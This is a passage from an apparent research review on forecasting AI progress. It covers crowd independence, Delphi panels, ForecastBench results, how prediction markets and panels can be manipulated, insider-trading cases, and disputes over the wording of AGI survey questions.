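In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found part of the explanation. They looked at how concentrated influence was and whether a few of the first estimates were enormous. In Zurich, for example, the median first estimate of murders in Switzerland in 2006 was 170, close to the true figure of 198, but a few wild guesses raised the mean to 838.

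When wild guesses dominate the mean, giving one person extra influence tends to help, because that person is unlikely to be the one with the wild guess. Equal influence works better when there are no wild guesses. Forecasts of costs and dates are often skewed by such guesses, but probabilities can't go above 100%, so extra influence should help less on yes-or-no questions. An organiser can also limit the effect of wild guesses by using the median, without showing forecasters each other's answers.

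### What happened when a platform hid its forecasts

Estimize is a website on which professional analysts, amateurs and students forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Da and Huang, in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, tracked what users looked at before forecasting. Those who viewed more public information gave less weight to their own private information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the group's average became less accurate because it reflected less of that private information.

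The researchers then worked with Estimize to hide other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen stocks. When users could see each other's estimates, the group's average beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time, according to WashU Olin's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019). That rose to 64% when the estimates were hidden, according to WashU's *Research on the wisdom of crowds*. Copying did the most damage when influential users forecast early. In autumn 2015, Estimize began hiding forecasts from users who hadn't yet made their own.

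The order in which people estimated and saw other estimates helps reconcile this result with Becker's. Becker's participants made a private estimate before they saw anyone else's, so the group's answer already included their own evidence. On the open version of Estimize, many users saw the crowd's forecast first, and some of what they knew never entered the average.

### Convergence in closed panels

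Delphi panellists give their first answers privately, which prevents the simplest kind of cascade. In later rounds they face much the same influence as the Zurich students who saw only an average. Anonymity hides who gave each answer, but panellists can still follow the group. Almaatouq and colleagues treat Delphi as a relatively decentralised method because no single panellist can dominate.

Suppose five experts expect the first commercial fusion plant in 2032, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2070. They see the median, 2040, and each moves halfway towards it. The range shrinks from 38 years to 19, but the median is still 2040. It would stay there however far each expert moved towards it, as long as nobody went past it. Feedback about the median can therefore make a panel look more certain without changing its central answer. If the median does move, somebody has changed their mind for another reason,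 perhaps after reading a colleague's argument.

Convergence isn't always a bad sign, as Delphi's good results in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment suggest. A panellist who had misread the question should change their answer. But readers need to see the spread of the first answers beside the final ones, along with the reasons panellists gave for changing.

Experts can also share a mistake before the first round. They may have trained in the same laboratories, read the same papers and attended the same meetings. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, and all are equally accurate, averaging n of them is as good as averaging

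n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, 12 experts are worth 2.8 independent ones, and 300 are worth 3.3. A much larger panel drawn from the same community hardly helps.

The virologists who overestimated novices in the laboratory trial are a likely example. They had all learned the same skills, so they could be wrong in the same direction without copying each other. Collecting answers privately can't correct this kind of error. An organiser would do better to add a few people with different experience, such as teachers who watch beginners fail.

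### One source behind many forecasts

Forecasters on different platforms can rely on the same source without seeing each other's answers. Some of the LEAP experts who gave high forecasts on the Millennium problems cited the same statement by the head of Google DeepMind. Even if fifty forecasters rely on the same statement, it is still only one piece of evidence.

A widely used dataset can have the same effect as copying. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave almost the same forecast, probably too low, for the length of software task that AI would complete by the end of 2026. Both groups could read the same METR results and extend the same trend, so their agreement may not be strong confirmation, even though they are different kinds of forecaster.

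AI may spread shared errors further because thousands of people can consult the same model. Switching to another company's model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three AI models forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, all now well behind the best.

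The second round reduced error by about 4% for three different models with the same background information, but did not help three copies of one model. This is consistent with copies sharing their mistakes, but the evidence is thin. Schneider and Schramm tested four arrangements without adjusting for the number of tests, and their one significant result would narrowly miss significance after a standard adjustment.

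### How much ForecastBench entries add to the price

Market prices are the easiest shared source to study, because ForecastBench shows entrants a price for each market question. Dominus used this in August 2026 to examine how much each entry had added to that price. The benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a forecast equal to the market price on the due date would score exactly zero. Entrants see a price from ten days earlier, so zero is slightly harder to reach.

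Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored no higher than they would have by submitting the old price unchanged.

The superforecasters and Cassi's AI system, which had the strongest evidence of beating the market price, scored about five and six points above that level. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market (lower is better). Others had singled out both entries before this analysis, so it is reasonable to test them without correcting for the number of other entries. Tested this way, both beat the market by more than chance would easily explain. They probably added information, but 57 questions are too few to be sure how much.

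These results don't prove that the other entrants copied. In one anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price, but an independent forecaster would also come close to a good price on many questions. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, which left little room to improve on them. The average entry did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%.

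One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." That may have been a sensible judgment, but it relied on the market price, so readers shouldn't count the two as independent estimates. If traders then consult AI systems whose inputs include the market price, their trades can reinforce that price without any new evidence.

### Which remedies work

The most reliable remedy is to record each person's private answer before showing them the group's. In the basic cascade model, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 20% to about 9% if the first 11 people answer privately and everyone after them sees the count. If the first 101 answer privately, it falls below 0.1%. Organisers can then let people discuss the question and revise their answers, as IDEA and SHELF do. Discussion corrects misunderstandings but makes the answers less independent, so organisers can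 publish both sets.

Chen, Fine and Huberman (2001), in *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups*, showed that private answers can work well. In five sessions, 8 to 13 students saw a few draws from an urn as weak clues to which of ten outcomes was true. They first traded in a small market, then saw new draws and privately reported probabilities, earning money under a logarithmic scoring rule. The researchers multiplied the reports together, adjusting for each person's attitude to risk, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

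They then measured how far each method's forecast was from the forecast of someone who had seen every draw. The average distance was about 1.2 for the market and 0.4 for the combined reports, compared with 1.7 for a forecast made with no information. The experiment was designed so that the students shared no evidence, but multiplying forecasts, like extremizing them, overcounts any evidence that people do share. A plain average is safer when nobody knows how much the evidence overlaps.

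Hidden periods, such as the one Metaculus uses when a question opens, apply the same idea to a public website. They keep only the early forecasts independent, so they work best when a question attracts many people quickly. If three people forecast before the site reveals the group's answer, everyone else sees a number based on three opinions. A site also can't hide prices on other platforms. A longer hidden period preserves more independent evidence but leaves readers without a forecast when they may need it most.

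Organisers can also reward people for improving the group's forecast rather than for their own accuracy. Suppose the group says 60% and the event happens. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who copies the group gets 0.16, while someone who says 70% gets 0.09. An organiser who pays only for improvement on the group's score pays the copier nothing and pays the other person for an improvement of 0.07. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, an experimental study, suggests that rewards for individual success can encourage copying.

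When forecasters are paid for improving the group's forecast, those who agree with it earn nothing for checking it, so an unchallenged forecast may have been well tested or ignored. For questions about the distant future, the organiser can't calculate the improvement until the outcome is known. Using the latest price as a stand-in, as SciCast did, rewards people for predicting the crowd's forecast.

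*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes giving more weight to people who hardly change their estimates after seeing others'. Becker's results offer some support, since the more accurate participants changed their estimates less. But some people who hardly change are merely stubborn, and forecasters who knew about the rule could gain influence by refusing to update.

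None of these measures deals with a source that everyone used before answering. To detect one, an organiser could ask forecasters to name their most important evidence and count how many relied on the same item. With AI systems, the organiser can also test for dependence on the market price by running each system with and without it. But a system that is as weak without the price as ForecastBench's own simple models will add almost nothing to the market, even though its forecasts will be more independent of it.

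## Manipulation

Forecasters who copy each other usually still want to be right, but other people want a forecast to be wrong in a particular direction because somebody will act on it. An AI company that is raising money benefits if investors expect powerful AI soon and if lawmakers believe the dangers are far off. Chipmakers' shareholders also gain when investors expect rapid progress. Campaigners for strict regulation may want forecasts to show early dates and high risks, while their opponents want late dates and low risks. An official can use an alarming forecast to ask for a bigger budget, or a calm one to justify doing nothing.

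Motives for manipulating prediction markets predate AI. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) note in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that politicians have bet on themselves to make their victory look likely. In 2003 the US cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, a planned market on geopolitical events, amid worries that terrorists would trade to divert attention from their real targets.

### What it costs to push a price

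Suppose an event has a true probability of 50%, and Hanson's automated market maker, with b = 100, also shows 50%. A lobbyist wants the public to see 70%. The necessary trade gains about 34 units if the event happens and loses about 51 if it doesn't. The average result is

100 × (0.5 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.5 ln(0.3/0.5)) = −8.7.

If a unit is worth a dollar, a 20-point distortion costs less than $9 on average. With b = 1,000, it would cost $87, still much less than an advertising campaign.

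But a trader who knows the true probability can profit from the distortion. By selling until the price returns to 50%, the trader can expect to earn exactly what the lobbyist expects to lose. If the lobbyist pushes the price up every day for a month and traders correct it each time, the lobbyist's total expected loss rises to about 260 units.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea, 2009) models a market in which traders suspect manipulation but don't know what price the manipulator wants. They allow for the likely bias, and the remaining uncertainty gives them more chances to profit from good information. More traders therefore find it worthwhile to become informed, which can make the price more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

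The argument depends on traders who know better, have money to spare and will collect their winnings reasonably soon. A question about what AI will do in 2035 may attract no such traders. Traders also have little reason to correct small distortions. Moving the price from 50% to 55% costs the lobbyist half a unit on average, so a trader who reverses the move earns only half a unit. The lobbyist could distort ten markets by five points each for less than it costs to distort one by 20.

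### Laboratory tests and 817 real markets

Early laboratory results favoured Hanson's view. Hanson, Oprea and David Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, paid some traders extra for a high price. These traders made higher offers, but the others became choosier about which offers to accept, and prices stayed as accurate as before. In a later experiment, *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (2008), Oprea and colleagues asked outsiders to make forecasts from the price alone. Some traders tried to mislead the outsiders, but the forecasts did not become measurably worse.

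Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and David Porter found the opposite in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2013). They gave manipulators plenty of money and no reason to care about trading losses, and the manipulators destroyed the information in the price and misled the people who relied on it. Together, the experiments suggest that a market can withstand a manipulator whose budget is similar to everyone else's. An AI company manipulating a market with a few dozen traders would have a far larger budget than the other traders.

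Because laboratory markets last minutes and involve a handful of people, Rasooly and Rozzi ran their test on Manifold, between December 2023 and April 2024. They chose 817 yes-or-no markets, many of them on politics, wars or AI, and randomly divided them into three groups. In one group they bought "yes" contracts until the price rose by five percentage points. In another they bought "no" contracts until it fell by five, and they left the third alone. They skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency (about $2) to move.

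The trades immediately pushed average prices in the two groups ten points further apart than they would otherwise have been. Other traders had reduced that extra gap to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

Markets with an above-average number of traders undid 33% of the push in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus undid 47%, compared with 23% for the others, although that difference could be due to chance. A second forecast should help because it gives traders something to compare the price with. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders who have no such comparison treat the price as evidence, adopt part of the distortion as their own belief, and have less reason to reverse it.

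Real money didn't prevent manipulation. In a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets where traders could exchange the site's currency for dollars, moving a price by four points cost $15.72 on average. The gap again shrank but hadn't closed after six days.

The trades did little damage to accuracy. After two months, prices were off by an average of just under three points, which adds only about 0.001 to the expected Brier score. An error of that size could still change a decision if an agency had promised to act once a forecast passed 50%. Rasooly and Rozzi made only one trade per market and think a real manipulator could do more by trading repeatedly. They left out markets that resolved after 2025 because these are less typical of other platforms, but they note that very distant questions, on which much of AI governance depends, may be fairly easy to manipulate.

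### Fake accounts, wash trades and bots

In a prediction poll, a manipulator needs accounts rather than money. Suppose 100 honest forecasters have answered a question on a site that uses Metaculus's recency-weighted median. If somebody then enters the same forecast from 13 fake accounts, those forecasts have just over half the total weight, and the attacker's number becomes the group forecast. With a plain median, the same attack would take 101 accounts. Bad scores don't deter the attacker, because the accounts are disposable. Honest forecasters can regain control by updating their forecasts, and the site can delete a burst of new accounts that all enter the same number.

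Moving the price on an automated market maker costs the same in total whether a manipulator uses one account or many. For example, ten accounts that each move the price by two points pay as much as one account that moves it by 20. But fake accounts hide who is behind the trades, and if a play-money site gives every newcomer a starting balance, they also provide money to trade with.

On an order book, one person with two accounts can trade with themselves, which is called wash trading. Suppose the best offer to buy a contract is 55 cents and the best offer to sell is 62. The manipulator offers a contract at 61 cents from one account and buys it with the other. The latest price is now 61 cents, and the manipulator has paid only fees. Onlookers can protect themselves by using the midpoint between the best offers, here 58.5 cents, instead of the latest price.

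Wash trading also inflates volume, which readers often take as a sign that a price is reliable. Some traders do it to qualify for a platform's rewards for active users. Allen Sirolly and colleagues at Columbia University estimated in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2025) that wash trading made up about a quarter of trading over three years on Polymarket, a large real-money prediction market. Rasooly and Rozzi's finding that busy markets resist manipulation is therefore reassuring only if the activity is real.

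Bots can correct prices or distort them. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, automated programs that look for mispriced contracts did much of the trading on Manifold, but the price pushes still lasted for weeks. A program that uses only prices can't tell a manipulator from an informed trader. Bots can also distort a price without anyone intending it. *Design and Analysis of a Synthetic Prediction Market using Dynamic Convex Sets* (Nakshatri, Menon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two programs with simple buying rules make the price swing up and down forever.

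A manipulator could also publish misleading articles for AI forecasters to find when they search the web, without trading in the market. If many systems read the same articles, one false claim could move several forecasts that look independent.

### Changing the answer

A trader can also profit by influencing the event or the source that settles the question. For example, Sweet (2026) reports in *Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets* that a former member of the US Congress was under investigation for allegedly betting against their own attendance at a presidential speech after saying they would go.

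AI companies have similar control over many of the events that people bet on. A Polymarket contract described in Struct's *Google Gemini Parlay* would pay out only if a Google model led the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at noon on January 31, 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 scored at least 40% on both the Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath benchmarks by the end of that month. The contract drew 536 traders and $177,000 in volume.

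Nothing suggests that anyone rigged this contract, but its terms left room for manipulation. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking members of the public to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A person who can recognise a model's style could vote for it repeatedly. A company could tune a model to please voters, or time a release to the deadline. The contract required all three conditions, so someone who had bet against it would have needed to block only one.

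Companies have reasons to chase high rankings even if nobody bets on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If the scores of 27 equally good versions differ only by random error, the best score will be about two standard errors too high. A forecaster who predicts the leaderboard correctly may therefore be predicting a company's testing strategy as much as the ability of its models.

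Sarma and colleagues recommend tests run by organisations outside the leading AI companies, with questions kept secret or replaced every month. Secret questions make it harder to train a model on the answers. They also give the few people who can see them valuable information to trade on.

### Trading on inside knowledge

An insider who trades honestly on what they know makes the price more accurate. Suppose a market gives a 30% chance that a company will release a model this week, and an employee knows that it will. On Hanson's market maker with b = 100, the employee earns about 115 units by moving the price to 95%, and the price's Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.0025. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket and its US rival Kalshi have courted insiders, arguing that their bets add "signal".

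Suspicious trades on AI companies drew attention in December 2025. Several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The pattern alone doesn't prove the traders were insiders, since outsiders also make lucky guesses about release dates.

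In 2026 OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the magazine *Wired*, adds that OpenAI did not identify the person or the trades. An analysis of Polymarket's public ledger had flagged 77 suspect positions in 60 accounts. The ledger doesn't show traders' names, but anyone can follow an account's bets and payments.

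The largest case involves a Google software engineer whom US prosecutors charged in May 2026. Prosecutors allege that the engineer risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million in profit, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). The bets were on Google's annual list of popular searches, not on AI. Prosecutors also allege that the engineer looked up the unpublished results in an internal tool and switched from one celebrity to another when the data changed. *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the defence asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

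The law is unsettled. *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that a US appeals court overturned a similar fraud conviction in 2025, ruling that confidential information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the business. Prosecutors must therefore show that Google's list has such value. An AI company could probably show this more easily for the test scores of an unreleased model. The separate charge of commodities fraud doesn't require the information to be property, but it raises the question of whether a bet on search rankings is a financial contract that US regulators have authority over.

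Insider trading also drives other traders away. Suppose an ordinary trader believes an event is 50% likely and offers "yes" contracts at 55 cents. The trader makes an average of 5 cents on each sale to a buyer without inside information, but loses 45 cents on each sale to a buyer who knows the event will happen. If one buyer in ten is an insider, the profit disappears. The trader must then raise the price or leave, which makes the market thinner and easier to manipulate.

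In *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (2022), Lawrence Choo, Todd Kaplan and Ro'i Zultan studied people who had to make decisions from market prices. When they suspected manipulation, these people made too little use of the information in the price, and their decisions were worse even in markets with no manipulators.

The platforms and regulators responded to the scandals during 2026:

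- In June, Kalshi began to score new markets for the risk of insider trading and manipulation. Traders in high-risk markets must say where they work, and Kalshi bars people it presumes to be insiders. Sweet reports the company's claim that its screening had stopped at least 100 potential insider trades.
- By August, Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the US Justice Department, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*. Prosecutors had already charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.
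- In November, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the US, finalised a rule that makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities. New reporting begins on 29 January 2027, as Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, explains.

The identity rule should also help against wash trading, since investigators could link several accounts to one person. A list of employers is less effective, because an employee can pass a tip to a friend. Sweet notes that Polymarket's main operations are also outside US jurisdiction.

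On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a further rule, "Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations" (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). It deals with contracts on activities that the law singles out, such as war and terrorism. The rule could affect bets on AI-enabled attacks, where a trader might profit by causing the harm.

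Legal insider trading would help AI governance only modestly. Insiders mostly have an edge on things their company controls, such as release dates, and the suspicious bets on GPT-5.2 came within about a week of its release. Bets that late are little help to a government that needs years to prepare. A government that wants to know how an unreleased model performs can require the company to report the results.

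### How an organiser can tilt a panel

A closed panel has no market price to manipulate, and strangers can't join under false names. But the organiser has much more power over the result than the operator of a market does, because the organiser chooses the experts. Suppose half the qualified experts expect a technology around 2035 and the other half around 2055. If the organiser invites eight people from the early group and four from the late one, the median will be near 2035. If the numbers are reversed, it will be near 2055, even though every expert answers honestly in both cases.

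Real groups can differ widely too, as the virologists and superforecasters did when they forecast the laboratory trial.

An organiser can also get the desired answer by choosing how to word the question. The expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. An organiser who wanted to calm the public could ask only about automation and report that experts do not expect the change until the next century. Even within one definition, the framing of the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

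Whoever pays for a panel may put pressure on its organiser. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. RAND, their publisher, names its funders and requires staff to disclose conflicts of interest. But complete independence is hard to achieve. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made the language models that drafted the review, which concerns the future of those companies' products. Readers should know this, although there is no sign that it skewed the text.

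### False feedback in Delphi

The organiser of a Delphi panel also writes the summary that experts see between rounds. Two early experiments tested what happens when that summary is false. In one, described in *The Delphi Technique: A Case Study* (1971), Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant asked people to rate goals for the University of Virginia's school of education. Participants gave one goal a low rating, but the researchers told them that the group had rated it highly. In the next round, participants rated it well above average. Cyphert and Gant concluded that Delphi could mould opinion as well as collect it.

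In *Experiments in Delphi Methodology* (1975), M. Scheibe, M. Skutsch and J. Schofer gave participants false figures for the group's ratings, and the participants' own ratings moved towards the false figures.

Both experiments concerned the importance of various goals, a question with no correct answer. Experts may resist a false median more strongly when they have evidence about a date or a cost. But evidence about distant technology is often weak, so a false median could still influence them.

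The change could escape notice, as a small example shows. Five experts expect the first commercial fusion plant in 2032, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2070, so the true median is 2040. The organiser tells them it is 2050, and each moves halfway towards that date. The new median is 2045. The organiser can now publish the second round truthfully, because the experts did give those answers. The median stays at 2045 if a third round uses honest feedback and the experts again move towards it.

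A selective summary can have the same effect even if it contains no false numbers. An organiser might pass on four arguments for an early date and one for a late date, and say this saves the panel's time. Panellists can't tell that arguments were left out because each knows only what they wrote.

### Panellists with something to gain

Experts may also slant their answers to serve their own interests. Panellists who work at AI companies know things that the others don't, but they may own shares and may want to avoid regulation. Academics have interests too, since an alarming forecast can attract grants.

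The formula used to combine forecasts affects how far a dishonest minority can move the result. Suppose nine honest experts put the probability of a risk at 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 50%. Three others believe it is 25% but want the published figure to be high.

| Answer from the three | Median of all 12 | Mean of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (honest) | 25% | 27% |
| 90% (strategic) | 32.5% | 43% |

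Using the median limits how far dishonest panelists can shift a panel's forecast, and a larger panel limits it further if they make up a small share. People from top AI labs made up 8% of the experts who responded to LEAP. If all of them gave extremely high answers, the panel's median would move only to about the 54th percentile of everyone else's forecasts.

Performance weights can make manipulation worse. In Cooke's model, an expert earns weight by answering seed questions well. A dishonest expert could answer those carefully, receive most of the weight, and then give a distorted answer to the target question. Accuracy prizes deter this only if the target question resolves while the expert still cares about the prize. For a forecast about 2040, requiring people to disclose their interests is more useful, because an analyst can then recalculate the result without those who have a stake in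 it.

### Cost, trace and repair

Each kind of manipulation differs in what it costs, what outsiders can see and who can put it right.

| Method | Main cost | What outsiders can see | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a price | Trading losses, often small in thin markets | The trades, but not the motive | Any trader |
| Fake accounts in a poll | Time and effort | A burst of similar forecasts, if the site shows them | The site's operator |
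| Influencing the source that settles a question | Depends on the source | Often nothing until later | The question writer, by choosing a safer source |
| Choosing a one-sided panel | Almost nothing | The member list, if the organiser publishes it | Someone who runs another panel |
| False feedback | Almost nothing | A mismatch between the summary and the first answers, if both are public | The organiser, by repeating the exercise |
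| Strategic answers | A lost accuracy prize at most | Unusual answers, if individual forecasts are public | An analyst with access to the answers |

An open record doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice manipulation. Each of Rasooly and Rozzi's trades moved a price by a plausible amount, so someone looking at a single market couldn't have known that the trade was random. They could measure the distortion only because they had hundreds of markets to compare. In the follow-up, they moved prices by four points instead of five because a string of identical moves might have looked suspicious.

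The record of trades is useful once somebody suspects wrongdoing. Sidley reports that online observers in the Google case began to speculate that the account belonged to an insider, and the engineer then allegedly removed its username. Investigators could still examine the trades. If a Delphi organiser deletes the first-round answers, investigators have no comparable record.

A panel can create its own public record. Before the first round, the organiser can publish the questions, the funders' names and the rules for choosing members. Afterwards, the organiser can release the summaries that panellists saw and each panellist's answers from every round, with names removed. Outsiders could then recalculate the medians, and panellists could check that their own answers appear correctly.

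Publishing names next to answers would reveal more, but it would end the anonymity that Delphi relies on, and some company employees would refuse to take part. In a large panel, the organiser can label answers by type of employer instead. In a panel of 12 with only one person from an AI company, that label would identify them, so an outside auditor would have to check the full records in private.

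## Wording, updating and settling questions

Even an honest organiser can publish a misleading forecast, because the result depends on how the question is worded, when people answer it and who decides what happened. The question of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive presents problems in all three areas, for both open systems and closed panels.

### One question, several definitions

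*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. It asked 1,714 of them when machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

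80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that occupations are just bundles of tasks. Machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation, so the forecast date for tasks should be no earlier than the date for occupations. It was 69 years earlier, and surveys in 2016 and 2022 produced a similar gap.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several reasons. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that machines would take over late. This may have made them think of hard cases. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. Some may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have thought about when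 employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions for both questions were to ignore adoption.

The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. On the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues gave the formats equal weight because they didn't know which was more accurate. The published date of 2047 therefore combines a forecast of about 2040 from the first format with one of about 2057 from the second.

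Other forecasters use "AGI" for different things again.

| Source | What AI must do | Physical work | Cost limit | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Beat human workers at every task | Included | Cheaper than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Beat human workers in every occupation | Included | Cheaper than people | 2116 |
| Metaculus | Pass a two-hour conversation test, two benchmarks and a robotics test | One test | None stated | 2033 |
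| LEAP | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | Five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Suppose a company releases a system that does all office work better than the best professionals, at three times their cost, but can't control a robot. It would meet LEAP's definition but fail the other three. A system that passed all of Metaculus's tests but lost track of any project lasting more than a day would settle the Metaculus question without meeting LEAP's definition. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition too strict about robots and too loose about long projects and original science.

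Some earlier surveys set a lower bar. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey whose definition covered more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than all of them, and compared machines with the median person paid to do each one.

Sarma and colleagues argue that open platforms tend to produce earlier dates because their questions need checkable criteria, and a narrow target is easier to reach than a broad one. This is plausible for the benchmarks in the Metaculus question, but the question's robotics test pushes the date later.

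Definitions also don't explain all the differences between forecasts. In 2022, 33 superforecasters used the Metaculus definition and gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave it the same chance of arriving by 2029. The wording was the same, so the difference must come from who was forecasting and from four years of news. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, showed an expected year of 2036. That figure is an average, which a few very late dates can pull well past the median, so it may not conflict with Metaculus's median of 2033.

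### The dispute over three scenarios

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow.

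When the institute published the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%.

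The pseudonymous writer titotal took the argument to the institute, and then published a full account in December. It shows that the report had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress? The main text reported the answers this way.
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? A footnote described the question this way.
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? This is what the institute had asked.

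In titotal's example, a respondent thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% likely if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

The vote share is harder to interpret. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so a respondent does best by giving the expected share. If rapid progress has probability p, a share a of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and a share b will choose it anyway if it doesn't, the expected share is

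pa + (1 − p)b.

Very different beliefs can lead to the same answer of 23%.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The institute's original wording suits a respondent who expects the future panel to be unanimous and correct, as in the first row. Few people would expect that, because the panel already disagrees about so much.

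Respondents probably didn't do these sums. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and a superforecaster who answered it admitted misreading it. Nobody can now tell how many respondents misread it, so no formula can turn the 23% back into a probability.

By 2 December the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Outsiders could find the error because the institute had published the full question.

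The institute still defended asking about votes, because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes, so the institute can score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the question separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what the panel will say. titotal replied that a single number can't separate the two, because a person who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel will vote at random whatever happens.

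titotal's solution is to ask for the probability of each scenario directly, and then add a question about the panel's vote that the institute can score. This seems clearly better, and it costs respondents only a little more time. titotal also accepted that the mistake affected one question out of 18 and didn't overturn the rest of the report.

**The slow scenario.** Bouchard had first objected that the survey had no separate option for respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher, though slowly. Bouchard put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%, and feared that calling them "slow" would anchor respondents on fast progress.

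Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so people who expected less progress could choose "slow". Some readers had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Adding scenarios would also have lengthened an already long question, and other LEAP questions allowed for forecasts of very little progress. Murphy did agree that the report should have included the words "best matching".

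Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, pointed out that the experts gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them evidently didn't see it as a high bar. Bouchard answered that people could also have cited a figure of 95% as proof that respondents had seen through the framing, so the argument can't rule out a framing effect.

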